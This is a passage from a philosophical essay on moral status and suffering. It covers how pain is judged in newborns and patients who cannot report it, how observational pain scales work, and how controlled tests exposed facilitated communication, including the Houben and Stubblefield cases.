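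Tooley had to qualify this claim at once by allowing that people keep their rights while they are asleep, when they don't want anything in the ordinary way, and when depression or brainwashing has taken away their wish to live. A deeper problem is that we often think a being has a right to something it can't yet imagine. A baby can inherit a house without any concept of property. A defender of Tooley could reply that the baby will want the house later, whereas a baby who dies will never want the life it lost. That difference is real, but it doesn't explain why we should protect only what a being wants now or will want later, and not also what would be good for it. Bradley similarly argues, in discussing the badness of death, that a toddler can have a reason to live without understanding what living or dying is.

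Even if Tooley is right, his condition applies only to the right to life. A right not to suffer requires wanting a pain to stop, which a being can do without picturing itself next year. A being could therefore have a right not to suffer without having a right to life, and many people already treat the two separately for animals. In *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death* (2015), McMahan describes an increasingly common view that factory farming is wrong because of the suffering, but that it is permissible to eat animals raised humanely and killed with little pain or terror.

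Peter Singer distinguishes the ethics of killing from the ethics of causing suffering. In *Practical Ethics* he uses "person" for a rational and self-conscious being, aware of itself as a distinct entity with a past and a future. He calls a being that is sentient but not self-conscious "merely conscious". Sentience is both necessary and sufficient for having interests, so a being can have them without self-awareness. Singer holds that we should give equal weight to similar interests no matter whose they are. Personhood matters to the ethics of killing because, as he argues in a passage that Bradley quotes, beings who understand that they exist over time can have preferences about the future, and so have more to lose.

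Bradley accepts the reasoning if welfare consists in satisfying preferences, but questions how many sentient beings it leaves out. A cow that sees grass on a hill and walks over to eat it seems to want something in the future. Death also prevents a being from forming and satisfying new preferences, which would have been good for it. He agrees that a cow may well lose less by dying than a human does, but thinks it can still lose a great deal.

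In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Tom Regan argues that every "subject of a life" has inherent value, and that all of them have it equally. Subjects of a life have beliefs and desires, perception, memory, emotions and a sense of their own future. They feel pleasure and pain, act to get what they want, and have lives that go well or badly for them. This standard seems more demanding than Singer's, but Regan offers it as a sufficient condition for inherent value, not a necessary one. He therefore doesn't rule out inherent value in people with severe amnesia, or in other beings that don't meet the standard. He was confident that normal mammals over a year old are subjects of a life, and thought we should give human infants the benefit of the doubt.

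The memory in Regan's list is also a general ability. Someone who forgets an operation still has plenty of other memories, so forgetting it doesn't stop her from being a subject of a life. The list doesn't imply that an experience has to be stored in memory to be bad for her.

### Whether equal suffering can matter less

The disagreements so far have been about how much a being can lose. Another question is whether it could be less wrong to cause pain to a person with a severe cognitive disability than to cause exactly the same pain, for the same length of time, to a university professor.

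Singer ties personhood to an individual's own capacities, but his principle rules out using personhood to discount an equal pain. McMahan used to hold almost the same view. In *Animals* (2003), he wrote that suffering of a given intensity and duration is "equally bad, or almost equally bad, wherever it occurs." He has since become less sure. *Suffering and Moral Status* (2021) argues that the reason not to cause suffering to sentient beings with no memory or desires is plausibly weaker than the reason not to cause the same suffering to a person. McMahan then asks whether most animals fall somewhere between these beings and persons.

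This is probably the most serious challenge to anyone who wants the thesis to have practical consequences, because people can accept that the being suffers and still give its suffering less weight. But the case is hard to imagine consistently. A being with no desires doesn't want its pain to stop. It may be like patients with pain asymbolia, who feel pain but don't mind it, and in that case it isn't suffering as much as the person is. If we insist that it minds the pain just as much, we seem to have given it a desire. So the intuition that its suffering matters less may be a suspicion that it suffers less.

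The suffering of a being with lower moral status would still count. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, explain that if a being has moral status, harming it is bad in at least one respect, and any justification has to take that harm into account.

Eva Kittay objects to ranking people by their capacities. Her daughter Sesha has a severe cognitive disability and can't speak, but she loves music and the people close to her. In *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005) and elsewhere, Kittay criticised Singer and McMahan for comparing people like Sesha with animals. She also thinks philosophers have written about such people without knowing much about them, and have underestimated their abilities and relationships. Someone who can't talk or solve problems may still show affection and have a sense of humour, which intelligence tests don't measure.

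Kittay's more philosophical objection is that moral status depends partly on relationships, not only on an individual's own characteristics. Everyone is "some mother's child", and a parent's care for a child makes sense only if other people also treat the child as someone who matters. She compares belonging to the human species with belonging to a family, whose members we don't expect to earn their place by passing a test.

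McMahan can accept that Sesha's mother has special reasons to look after her. He doubts that this explains why a stranger should treat Sesha better than an animal with similar abilities, since the stranger has no such relationship with either. In *Our Fellow Creatures* (2005), he also rejects the argument that all humans share a higher status because certain advanced capacities are part of human nature, even if some humans lack them. If a chimpanzee could discuss philosophy, nobody would refuse to treat it as a person just because philosophy isn't in the nature of chimpanzees. If its own abilities can raise its status regardless of its species, it isn't obvious why a human's status should depend on abilities that other humans have.

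Kittay's side can answer the chimpanzee objection by saying that there may be more than one way to have full status. The chimpanzee would qualify through its own abilities, and Sesha through her place in a human community. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain why a place in the community should be enough. Kittay could also point out that strangers often have duties because of other people's relationships. A hospital has to take a parent's bond with a child seriously even though none of the staff share it. But this seems to make Sesha's claim on the hospital depend partly on having a mother who loves her, and an orphan with the same disability surely has just as strong a claim. Kittay's idea that everyone is some mother's child is meant to cover the orphan, but it relies less on an actual relationship.

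Kittay's factual complaint may be more important in practice. If McMahan's theory is right, people's status can depend on how well others judge their capacities, and those who can't speak are the easiest to misjudge. This is a reason to be very careful about using the theory, though not a reason to think it's false. In any case, Singer and Kittay agree that Sesha's pain counts as much as the professor's.

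### Whether foresight makes pain better or worse

The same pain may also cause more or less suffering depending on what the being understands about it. An adult having a tooth drilled knows that it will be over in ten minutes and that she will be better off afterwards, but a baby having a blood test knows neither. The philosopher Sahar Akhtar argued in 2011 that pain can sometimes be worse for animals than for us because they can't look ahead to its end. Singer gives the example of a wild animal that someone captures to help it. The animal can't tell this apart from an attempt to kill it, so it is just as terrified.

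An explanation can help a great deal, as it did for the man who received a paralysing drug by mistake, but it would not help a baby or a cow.

Singer also makes the opposing argument, that beings without foresight are spared dread. If scientists kidnapped adults at random from parks for painful experiments, everyone who enjoyed walking there would be afraid. Animals that had no idea what was coming would suffer only during the capture and the experiment. Foresight also doesn't always bring comfort during pain. A patient who knows that her cancer is spreading may suffer more from an ache than someone who thinks she has strained a muscle.

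Memory and self-awareness can increase or reduce total suffering, depending on the case. For an invented example, suppose an adult spends five hours worrying about a ten-minute dental procedure. If the worry is rated 1 out of 10 and the pain of the drilling 6, multiplying each rating by the number of minutes gives 300 points of worry and 60 of pain. A baby who had the same procedure without warning would have only 100 points even if every minute were rated 10. Now suppose both are in pain for ten hours after an unexpected accident. If knowing that she will recover lowers the adult's rating from 8 to 5, she has 3,000 points, while the baby, still at 8, has 4,800.

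A lack of foresight is a poor reason to give babies or people with dementia less pain relief in general. They may suffer less than other people before a planned injection, but quite possibly more during a long illness.

The argument that they suffer more can also go too far, as when people describe a being that lives in the present as though its pain would seem to last forever. Such a being is supposed to have no idea of the future, so it can't believe that its pain will never end, even if it doesn't know that the pain will end.

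## How pain is judged in those who cannot report it

A newborn having surgery can't tell anyone that it hurts and won't remember the operation. Into the 1980s, many doctors gave newborns little or no anaesthetic for major surgery. Some believed newborns couldn't feel pain, and some believed any pain didn't need relief because the baby would forget it. But a baby may feel pain even if it can't report it or remember it later.

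### Operating on newborns without anaesthetic

Anaesthetists usually gave babies nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic, and a muscle relaxant. In *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses*, Anand, Sippell and colleagues (1988) attributed the widespread use of this combination to concern about the side effects of other anaesthetics. Some babies received only the muscle relaxant.

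Jeffrey Lawson, born in February 1985 at 26 weeks and weighing 680 grams, had heart surgery without pain relief, according to IFLScience's *In 1985 a newborn underwent heart surgery without pain relief*. Surgeons in Washington, D.C. operated to close a blood vessel near his heart that normally closes by itself soon after birth. The anaesthetist paralysed him with pancuronium but gave him nothing for pain. He died about five weeks later, and his mother, Jill Lawson, learned only afterwards how the operation had been done. A history quoted in TYWKIWDBI's *Neonatal surgery without anaesthesia* (2018) describes how the mothers of two premature babies wrote to the journal *Birth* in 1986 to protest against the "barbarism" of such surgery. Jill Lawson later wrote about the subject for operating-room nurses in *Unanesthetized Infants Question Raised Again* (Lawson, 1988).

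According to the same history, doctors repeatedly justified this by saying that infants couldn't perceive pain and that strong anaesthetics were too dangerous for them.

The claim about perception rested partly on anatomy. Many of a newborn's nerves don't yet have a full coating of myelin, which speeds up signals. Incomplete myelin slows signals but doesn't stop them, and *History and Overview of Neonatal Pain* points out that they have a shorter distance to travel in a baby. Anand and Hickey (1987) described two other traditional arguments: that babies without memories of painful experiences couldn't interpret pain as adults do, and that a high pain threshold would help protect a baby during birth.

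Doctors feared that opiates would depress a newborn's heart and lungs, and The Harvard Crimson reported in 1992 that earlier drugs for deep anaesthesia had often caused such problems. A doctor could believe that a premature baby felt pain during surgery and still think that a strong anaesthetic was more likely to kill the baby than to help. *Fetal Pain* (Dominsky and Solt, 2026) says that many clinicians in the 1980s cited the risks of opiates rather than evidence that newborns were insensitive.

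Still, the two reasons supported each other, because even a small risk from a painkiller seems too high if a baby feels nothing. If the baby may be in agony, it makes sense to accept some risk and look hard for a safer drug.

### The trials of stronger anaesthetics

Kanwaljeet Anand and his colleagues tested whether stronger anaesthetics would help or harm newborns. In *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987), 16 premature babies had the same operation as Jeffrey Lawson. All received nitrous oxide and d-tubocurarine, the drug that paralysed Scott Smith without making him unconscious. Eight also received fentanyl, an opioid painkiller.

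The eight babies without fentanyl had much larger rises in adrenaline, noradrenaline and several other stress hormones, and in blood glucose and lactate. Urine tests on the second and third days after surgery suggested that they were breaking down more muscle. They also had more trouble with their circulation and metabolism. In the 1988 trial, Anand and colleagues randomised 36 newborns to the usual method with or without halothane, an anaesthetic gas. The babies without halothane again had the larger stress response.

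In 1992 Anand and Paul Hickey published a trial of 45 newborns having heart surgery. Thirty had deep anaesthesia with a high dose of the opioid sufentanil, followed by a continuous opioid infusion for 24 hours. The other 15 had lighter anaesthesia with halothane and morphine, followed by occasional doses of morphine and diazepam. The deeply anaesthetised babies had lower levels of stress hormones and fewer serious infections. None of the 30 died, compared with 4 of the 15.

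If treatment had made no difference to who died, the chance of all four deaths falling in the smaller group would be just under 1%. Deep anaesthesia therefore probably saved lives, though with so few deaths we can't say how many. The groups also had different care after surgery, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the anaesthetic. Both groups had some anaesthesia, so the trial didn't test surgery without it, which is what Jeffrey Lawson had.

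These trials were good evidence against some doctors' view that strong anaesthetics were too dangerous for babies. They were less direct evidence against the view that babies felt nothing, because a doctor who believed that could still give fentanyl to prevent complications.

### What stress hormones can show

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of something that damages or threatens the body. It normally leads to pain, but it can happen without any experience, as when a reflex pulls back the foot of someone whose spinal cord has been cut. Stress hormones show that the body has registered an injury, but not whether anyone felt it.

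Dominsky and Solt describe a 1990s experiment in which researchers put a needle into a vein in one of two places. In some fetuses it went into a vein inside the liver, where there are nerves, and in others into the umbilical cord where it joins the placenta, where there are none. Stress hormones rose within minutes only when the needle went through tissue with nerves, and the painkiller fentanyl reduced the response. So the fetuses were reacting to the injury, not just to the procedure. But such responses begin at around 18 to 20 weeks, several weeks before the connections that carry sensory signals start to enter the outer layer of the brain, and many scientists doubt that a fetus can feel anything at that stage.

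Fentanyl's effect doesn't prove that pain was felt either. Opioids act on the spinal cord and brainstem as well as on higher parts of the brain, so they could reduce a stress response even in someone who felt nothing. Pain can also occur without signs of stress. In the study by Sanders and colleagues, half of the patients who squeezed a hand after intubation showed no bodily signs of stress.

The hormone results were still some evidence that newborns feel pain. Sceptics had argued that a newborn's nervous system was too immature to process pain signals, and they would surely have counted it in their favour if surgery had had no effect on the hormones. If that result would have made pain less likely, the opposite result must make it more likely, at least slightly.

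Anatomical evidence also suggested that newborns can feel pain. Harvard Medical School's *The Long Life of Early Pain* reports that, according to Anand and Hickey, a newborn's skin has at least as many pain-sensing nerve endings per unit area as an adult's, and the pain pathways reach the cortex. KQED cautions that nobody knows whether these connections are mature enough for infants to experience pain quite as adults do.

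### Circumcision and later vaccinations

Anna Taddio and her colleagues in Toronto looked for effects that lasted after the pain had stopped. In a 1997 study, they observed 87 baby boys during routine vaccinations at four or six months. Some had not been circumcised. The others had been circumcised as newborns in an earlier trial, which had randomly assigned them to receive a numbing cream or a placebo cream first. An assistant who didn't know which group each boy was in scored videos of the injections.

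The boys circumcised with the placebo cream reacted most strongly. Their pain scores rose by about 5 points out of 10 at the injection, compared with about 3 for the uncircumcised boys, and they cried for longer. The boys given the numbing cream fell in between.

Families who choose circumcision may differ from those who don't, so the comparison with uncircumcised boys is not very reliable. The comparison between the two creams is more reliable because each boy received one at random. It suggests that a few minutes of surgery affected how these boys reacted to a needle months later, although none of them could have remembered the surgery.

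This could have been implicit memory, such as a learned fear of being held down and hurt. It could also have been a lasting change in how strongly the nerves respond to injury, which might happen even if the baby had felt nothing. The study therefore doesn't prove that circumcision was painful, though babies' screams during it make that hard to doubt.

Later research has found effects in both directions. Harvard Medical School describes Canadian studies in which children who had been in intensive care as newborns complained of unexplained pain more often at the age of four. But parents of other such children have rated them as less sensitive to pain than other toddlers. Doctors therefore can't assume that pain has no lasting effect just because a baby won't remember it. And even if Taddio and her colleagues had found no lasting effect, the circumcision could still have hurt.

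### Rewriting the definition of pain

Anand was also one of two critics who complained in 1996 that the International Association for the Study of Pain's 1979 definition left out those who can't describe their pain. In *Does the IASP definition of pain need updating?*, Aydede replies that they had overlooked the word "or". The definition covered experiences "associated with" tissue damage "or described in terms of such damage". A baby with a surgical wound meets the first condition, which doesn't require speech. The association had added the second condition for adults with chronic pain whose doctors could find no injury and might dismiss them as imagining it. Aydede is right about the logic, but doctors treating patients could also misread the definition, since specialists did so for twenty years.

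*The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) describes how a 14-member task force arrived at the new definition. The members wanted to avoid suggesting that pain requires speech, and most at first preferred the phrase "perceived as such damage". Critics pointed out that this wording might still exclude patients who cannot speak. A newborn, for example, may hurt without perceiving anything *as* damage.

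The task force then consulted Peter Singer, who brought in two other philosophers, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea. They replied that the old definition confused what pain is with how others can tell that someone is in pain. They suggested defining pain by what the experience is like and listing its signs separately, including verbal, behavioural, physiological and neural ones.

The final definition mostly follows this advice. It compares one experience with another instead of mentioning descriptions, and the signs are in the notes. According to one note, which IASP (2022) repeats in its summary, a patient's inability to communicate doesn't rule out pain, but this doesn't help a nurse decide whether a particular patient is in pain. Another note covers the opposite mistake, inferring pain from activity in sensory neurons alone.

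The new text still has critics. In *Terminology matters*, Canepa, Raffini and Ramenghi (2024) object to a remark in the 1979 notes that people learn to apply the word "pain" through early injuries, because the remark is hard to apply to newborns. The 2020 notes still say that people learn the concept of pain through life experience. But a child can feel pain before she learns the word for it, so the remark needn't exclude anyone.

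### How observational scales work

To judge pain in a patient who cannot report it, nurses usually use a checklist of behaviour. One of the best known for dementia is Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD), which Victoria Warden, Ann Hurley and Ladislav Volicer published in 2003. An observer watches the patient for a few minutes and scores each of five items from 0 to 2, giving a total between 0 and 10.

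| PAINAD item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breathing | Normal | Occasionally laboured | Noisy and laboured |
| Negative sounds | None | Occasional moan or groan | Repeated calling out, loud moaning or crying |
| Face | Smiling or blank | Sad, frightened or frowning | Grimacing |
| Body | Relaxed | Tense, pacing or fidgeting | Rigid, fists clenched or striking out |
| Consolability | No need to console | Voice or touch distracts or reassures | Nothing consoles |

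A woman who frowns, fidgets and moans now and then, but settles when someone holds her hand, scores 4 on the scale. She may be in pain, but a woman who is frightened because she doesn't recognise her room could score the same. The scale can also miss pain, because a blank face scores 0 and Parkinson's disease can leave a person's face blank whatever she feels.

*Assessment and management of pain/nociception in patients with disorders of consciousness* explains that researchers developed the Nociception Coma Scale because no existing scale was designed for people with severe brain injuries. The original scale scored four kinds of response, but one of them, eye movement, hardly differed between painful and harmless stimuli, so the revised version dropped it. The examiner usually presses hard on the patient's fingernail and scores the three remaining kinds of response.

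| Response | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movement | None | Abnormal posture | Pulls the limb away | Reaches for the painful spot |
| Sound | None | Groan | Other vocal sound | Intelligible words |
| Face | None | Reflex mouth movement or startle | Grimace | Cry |

The maximum score is 9. A patient who pulls her hand away, groans and grimaces scores 5. *Mindsight* sets the cut-off at which a patient is likely to feel pain at 4, and *Cortical Responsiveness to Nociceptive Stimuli in Patients with Chronic Disorders of Consciousness* describes the same cut-off as suggesting "aware pain perception".

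### Checking a scale without self-report

When patients can't report their pain, nobody knows the correct score on a pain scale. Researchers therefore can't check the scale directly, as they could check a kitchen scale with a known weight. They have to use indirect checks, and each of these has a weakness.

One way to check a pain score is to see whether two observers give the same score. If they do, they are probably seeing the same grimace, but they could both be wrong about what it means.

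Another approach is to compare the scale with other scales. Formisano, Aloisi and colleagues (2024), in *Nociception Coma Scale—Revised with Personalized Painful Stimulus Versus Standard Stimulation*, found that scores on the pain scale were moderately correlated with scores on the standard bedside examination of responsiveness in 61 patients at European rehabilitation centres. But both scores depend largely on whether the patient can move, so a patient who felt pain but couldn't move would score low on both.

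Formisano and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether pressing a fingernail is a good test for pain. For each patient, they looked for something in ordinary care that seemed to hurt, most often opening a stiff hand. These personal stimuli produced higher scores than the fingernail test, typically by about a point, partly because the staff had picked whichever stimulus consistently produced the highest scores. But many patients scored 0 on the fingernail test, and the results are a good reason not to conclude that nothing hurts them.

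Researchers can also check whether scores rise during events that would hurt most people. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2022) found in *Pain assessment during physiotherapy and noxious stimuli* that the scores of 93 patients differed significantly between rest, physiotherapy and a painful stimulus. This shows that the scale responds to nociception, but an unconscious patient's reflexes might too.

The last check is whether scores fall after a patient takes a painkiller. They did when Warden and her colleagues tested PAINAD, though on only 19 residents. But opioids also make people drowsy, so a patient may moan less after taking one even if the pain has not eased.

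A lower pain score may not mean that a newborn feels less pain. Hospitals have long given babies a little sugar solution before a needle to soothe them. In 2010 Rebeccah Slater and her colleagues randomly assigned 59 newborns to get either sugar solution or plain water before a heel prick for a blood test. The babies who had sugar scored lower on a standard pain scale based on facial expression, heart rate and oxygen levels, averaging 5.8 compared with 8.5. But the brain's electrical response to the prick was about the same in both groups. Sugar may calm a baby's face without relieving the pain, or it may make the pain less unpleasant in a way that this brain response doesn't measure. The trial couldn't distinguish between these explanations because babies can't report what they feel.

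### Brain scans and recent work

Brain measures have a similar problem. *Cortical responses to salient nociceptive and not nociceptive stimuli* describes a study of 15 vegetative patients in which painful stimulation activated the first area of the cortex to receive touch and pain signals, but the activity spread no further. Other researchers have found activity in more areas of such patients' brains, including one associated with the unpleasantness of pain.

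The wider pattern may show only that a patient's brain has detected something important, not that the patient feels pain. In 2016, Tim Salomons and his colleagues scanned two people who had been born unable to feel pain, and stimuli that would hurt most people produced much the same pattern in them.

In *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?* (2025), Derick Wade and Andrew Hanrahan conclude that unconscious patients who show pain behaviour probably have an unpleasant experience, which they neither anticipate nor remember. Their main reason is that the brainstem and midbrain networks that respond to injury are evolutionarily old, widespread and hard to destroy. They accept that scans can change how likely pain seems but can't show that a patient is experiencing it.

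This is plausible, but Wade and Hanrahan's argument has a gap. Earlier in the paper, they class groaning and grimacing as automatic behaviours that are not evidence of consciousness. To infer an experience from these behaviours, they have to assume that the lower brain can produce one without much help from the cortex, and scientists disagree about whether it can. Wade and Hanrahan have a stronger case when they say that the absence of pain behaviour doesn't show that there is no pain.

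Other researchers are trying to automate the observer's job. *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning*, from August 2026, is about estimating pain by computer in patients who can't report it. It cites figures of 10 to 14 painful procedures a day for babies in intensive care. No nurse could watch every baby all day, but a computer could, and it might detect small movements that people miss. Its developers would still have to check its estimates against something other than self-report, since these babies can't describe their pain.

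### When a missing sign counts against pain

None of these methods measures pain directly, but the absence of a sign can still be evidence if pain would normally produce that sign. If a healthy four-year-old falls off a swing and goes straight back to playing, her arm probably isn't broken, because a child with a broken arm would almost certainly cry. Jeffrey Lawson's stillness was no evidence either way, because the paralytic pancuronium would have kept him still whether or not he was in pain.

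A missing sign counts against pain only to the degree that we would expect the sign if the patient were in pain. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a patient is in pain, and that she would never grimace unless she were. The table shows how likely we should think it is that she is in pain if she doesn't grimace.

| Chance of a grimace if she is in pain | Chance that she is in pain, given no grimace |
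| --- | --- |
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 0% | 50% |

As with a negative brain test, how much a missing sign of pain lowers the chance of pain depends on how often the sign appears both with and without pain. If a man with dementia grimaces 90% of the time when he is in pain and 80% of the time when he isn't, a calm face lowers the chance that he is in pain from 50% to only 33%.

We cannot judge whether an operation hurt a baby by whether the baby remembers it, and the same is true of a patient given the amnestic drug that Dennett imagined. Crying is a better guide in a healthy newborn, but an imperfect one. In Newswise's *Babies Feel Pain Even if They're Not Crying*, the neurobiologist Maria Fitzgerald explains that her research has moved away from judging infants' pain by their behaviour.

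An assessor can easily count the same missing evidence several times. If a patient scores 0 for movement, sound and facial expression because a brain injury has paralysed her, the three scores together are no stronger evidence that she isn't in pain than one of them would be.

Under the rule, silence is not evidence of pain. In the last row of the table the chance stays at 50%, and that figure has to come from other evidence, such as what is being done to the patient, the state of her nervous system and what similar people say about the same procedure. For example, doctors sometimes have to put a breathing tube into an adult who is awake, and *New techniques, new challenges* quotes one such patient who said it felt "like I would suffocate". Babies have the same procedure and can't describe it, so the adult's description is some of the best evidence we have of what it might be like for them.

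## When apparent communication misleads

A patient's description of an experience is good evidence only if the words are the patient's own. In facilitated communication, a helper holds a disabled person's hand or arm over a keyboard, and the typed words often turn out to be the helper's. People who trust these words make the opposite mistake from doctors who thought newborns felt nothing because they couldn't say so.

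### Testing who is typing

The Australian educator Rosemary Crossley developed facilitated communication, and the education professor Douglas Biklen later promoted it in the United States. Its supporters believed that many autistic people who don't speak have normal language and intelligence but can't control their bodies well enough to show it. A facilitator was supposed only to steady the person's hand while the person chose the letters.

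Researchers can check this by giving the person information that the facilitator doesn't have. Douglas Wheeler and colleagues did so at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in New York State for *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (1993). They expected to show that the method worked. They chose the 12 autistic residents who seemed best at it, along with nine facilitators. Nine of the 12 regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations, according to *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, published on a website critical of the method. The facilitators picked pictures of familiar objects, let the participants get used to the room and gave them breaks.

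A screen let the researchers control what each person saw. They asked the participants to name or describe the pictures in several conditions.

| What the facilitator did | What the facilitator saw | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held the participant's hand or arm | No picture | No correct names |
| Gave only spoken encouragement | No picture | No correct names |
| Held the participant's hand or arm | The same picture as the participant | Some correct names |
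| Held the participant's hand or arm | A different picture | The only "correct" names were for the facilitator's picture |

In *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi report that staff who didn't know the method judged the answers. The staff found no clear correct response to the participant's picture in 180 trials. That total presumably excludes trials in which the participant and facilitator saw the same picture, since the paper reports that the pairs named some of those correctly.

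The last row of the table is the most informative because it shows cases in which someone typed the name of a picture that only his facilitator had seen. Supporters of the method say that autistic people have trouble finding words under pressure. That could explain why someone fails to name a picture of a key, but it can't explain this result.

SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts* includes a second study from 1993, in which Eberlin and colleagues tested 21 autistic people before and after 20 hours of training. The facilitators couldn't see or hear the questions, and nobody showed any unexpected ability to read or communicate. If we treat the 33 people in the two studies as one random sample, up to 9% of similar users might still be able to pass such a test, by the usual 95% standard. The studies are very strong evidence against trusting the method in general, but they can't prove that no user has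 written anything themselves.

### How a sincere helper can write the words

Wheeler and colleagues concluded that the facilitators were determining the words without knowing it. The way the typing feels to a facilitator makes this easier to believe. She expects a certain letter and moves very slightly towards it, as people do with a Ouija board. The hand she is holding may move a little at the same moment, so it seems to her that the other person is leading. A sensible word then appears, which strengthens her belief that he is writing.

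The psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues tested parts of this explanation in 2003, in experiments that Skeptical Inquirer (2010) describes. In one, they told people to answer questions at random. The answers still tended to be correct, and the people denied that their knowledge had influenced them. In another, volunteers acted as facilitators for healthy partners. Both wore headphones, but only the facilitators heard the questions. The pairs still answered more questions correctly than expected by chance, and did better on the easy ones. Facilitators who believed more strongly in the method were more likely to credit the answers to their partners.

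A facilitator's honesty is not evidence that the words come from the person she is helping. Even a message containing something she doesn't remember knowing could come from her, because she may have learned it from the family and forgotten.

### The dispute over assisted typing today

*Facilitated Communication*, from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), states that the technique is discredited and that nobody should use it. ASHA's *A Number of Organizations Caution Against Use of FC and RPM* adds that people should not treat information obtained this way as the disabled person's communication. AAIDD's *Facilitated Communication and Rapid Prompting Method* (2019) lists bodies representing American paediatricians, psychologists and child psychiatrists among those that don't support the technique.

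In newer methods, such as the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, the helper usually holds a letter board instead of the person's hand. The National Autism Center regards these as versions of the same practice because a helper can still influence the message, for instance by moving the board or giving cues.

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) opposes the speech association's position. It argues that the evidence is too incomplete to presume that no user's words are their own, and that this presumption threatens nonspeaking people's right to communicate. It also objects that the association developed its position without autistic self-advocates. Supporters of assisted spelling have recently gained political influence in the United States. PhillyVoice's *MAHA's treatments for autism* (2026) reports that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed two people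 who use it to a federal autism panel. One of them, Elizabeth Bonker, typed her comments for the article on a keyboard that her mother held.

ASAN is right about the stakes, because taking away the keyboard would silence someone who really is typing. But the evidence justifies doubting the words until someone has tested them, and a test can be quick. A researcher can show the person an object while her helper is out of the room, then ask her to name it when the helper returns. Someone who really is typing could still fail, so it makes sense to repeat the test on different days. The speech association's general rule is a reasonable starting point, but it shouldn't stop anyone from recognising a person who passes.

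### Rom Houben

Rom Houben's case shows that words attributed to a person may not be theirs, even if the person is conscious. Doctors considered Houben, a Belgian man, vegetative for 23 years after a car crash in 1983. The neurologist Steven Laureys scanned his brain in the 2000s and found signs of consciousness. In November 2009, newspapers around the world reported that Houben could type with a facilitator's help and had described the discovery as his "second birth".

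Laureys had checked the typing by showing Houben his car keys, and Houben had apparently typed "key". But the facilitator may have been in the room and seen the keys, according to KPBS's *Story Of Book-Writing Coma Patient Debunked* (2010). *Rettung für die Verschütteten* (Dworschak, 2010) describes a stricter test that Laureys then ran with another facilitator. Researchers spoke a word to Houben or showed him one of 15 objects while the facilitator was away. He typed no correct answers when she returned. In a separate test by a Belgian sceptics' group, the typing turned to gibberish when someone hid the keyboard from the facilitator, as Skeptical Inquirer reports.

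The messages were therefore not Houben's, but the scans still suggested that his original diagnosis was wrong. ABC News' *Words of Man Thought to be 'Vegetable' Were False* (2010) explains that doctors couldn't tell from the scans whether he was fully conscious and locked in, or only minimally conscious. The scans were weaker evidence than a brain test in which a patient follows instructions. Dworschak reports that an attempt at functional MRI had failed because spasms kept moving Houben's head.

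If Houben was conscious, the false messages may have harmed him. He would have heard other people discussing opinions he had never expressed, with no way to object. The messages also delayed the discovery that they were false, because someone else was in effect refusing to be tested on his behalf. Laureys said that whenever he asked through the original facilitator whether Houben would take a test, the typed reply was that Houben didn't trust the scientists.

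Another of Laureys's patients, with a similar brain injury, reportedly answered 15 control questions correctly. Laureys concluded that doctors have to check each patient individually. This result is hard to assess because he had declined to give the sceptics' group details of the case, saying he would publish them later.

### Anna Stubblefield and D.J.

In a later case, words typed with a facilitator were the main evidence that a man had consented to sex. Anna Stubblefield, a philosophy professor at Rutgers University–Newark, began using facilitated communication in 2009 with a man known in court as D.J., who has cerebral palsy and doesn't speak. The typed messages seemed to come from a thoughtful student. In 2011 she told his mother and brother, who were his legal guardians, that she and D.J. were in love and had had sex.

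A jury convicted her of aggravated sexual assault in 2015, and the judge sentenced her to 12 years in prison. In 2017 an appeal court ordered a new trial because the first judge had wrongly excluded defence evidence about D.J.'s ability to communicate. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in 2018 and was sentenced to the time she had already served. She seems to have believed that D.J. had typed his consent, but if the typing worked as it did in Wheeler's study, she had produced the message herself.

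In a 2017 essay for *The New York Times*, McMahan and Singer argued that if D.J. was profoundly cognitively impaired, he couldn't understand what sexual violation means, and perhaps had no concept of consent. They accepted that Stubblefield might still have wronged him, but thought his impairment made it less clear what the wrong was. They also thought it reasonable to assume that he had enjoyed the experience, since he could have struggled.

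Disability scholars and other critics strongly objected that someone's inability to consent is normally a reason to protect him from sex, and doesn't make the act less serious. They also rejected the inference from his not struggling, because a person may stay still out of fear or confusion, and cerebral palsy can make it hard to control one's movements. The second objection is very strong, because we know very little about what D.J. would have done if frightened. His family would have been better able to judge, but they weren't there.

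The first objection doesn't depend on how D.J. felt. If he experienced nothing unpleasant, a hedonist would have difficulty identifying a harm, though she could still condemn the risk Stubblefield took. On an objective list theory, being used in this way might be bad for him even if he enjoyed it. And a person can wrong someone without lowering his welfare, for example by reading his diary and telling nobody. McMahan and Singer were right that D.J.'s understanding affects what kind of harm he could suffer. But a frightening or painful experience could be bad for him even if he didn't understand it, and they had too little evidence to assume that his experience was pleasant.

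### How false words replace someone's interests

False communication can cause harm even when nobody intends to exploit anyone. Suppose a woman with toothache turns away from her food, and her facilitator types "I'm tired of soup". Her carers trust the typed sentence more than her own behaviour, so they bring her something else. Without the sentence, they might have wondered why she wasn't eating and looked in her mouth.

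The same thing can happen with larger decisions. Wheeler and colleagues warned that people might use typed messages to decide where a client lived or what medication he took. A resident who likes his home could lose it because his facilitator thinks anyone would want to leave. The method has also produced false accusations of sexual abuse, which can separate a child from her parents.

Amy Lutz, whose adult son is autistic, told PhillyVoice that every interaction with these methods turns someone like him into "a puppet". She also objected that people subjected to spelling don't get an evidence-based education. Tools that a person uses independently, such as picture boards, may let him express much less, but what he expresses is his own. Even if he can choose only between pictures of a bath and a walk, he has more say over his afternoon than he would if a facilitator wrote essays for him.

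### What language models say about feelings

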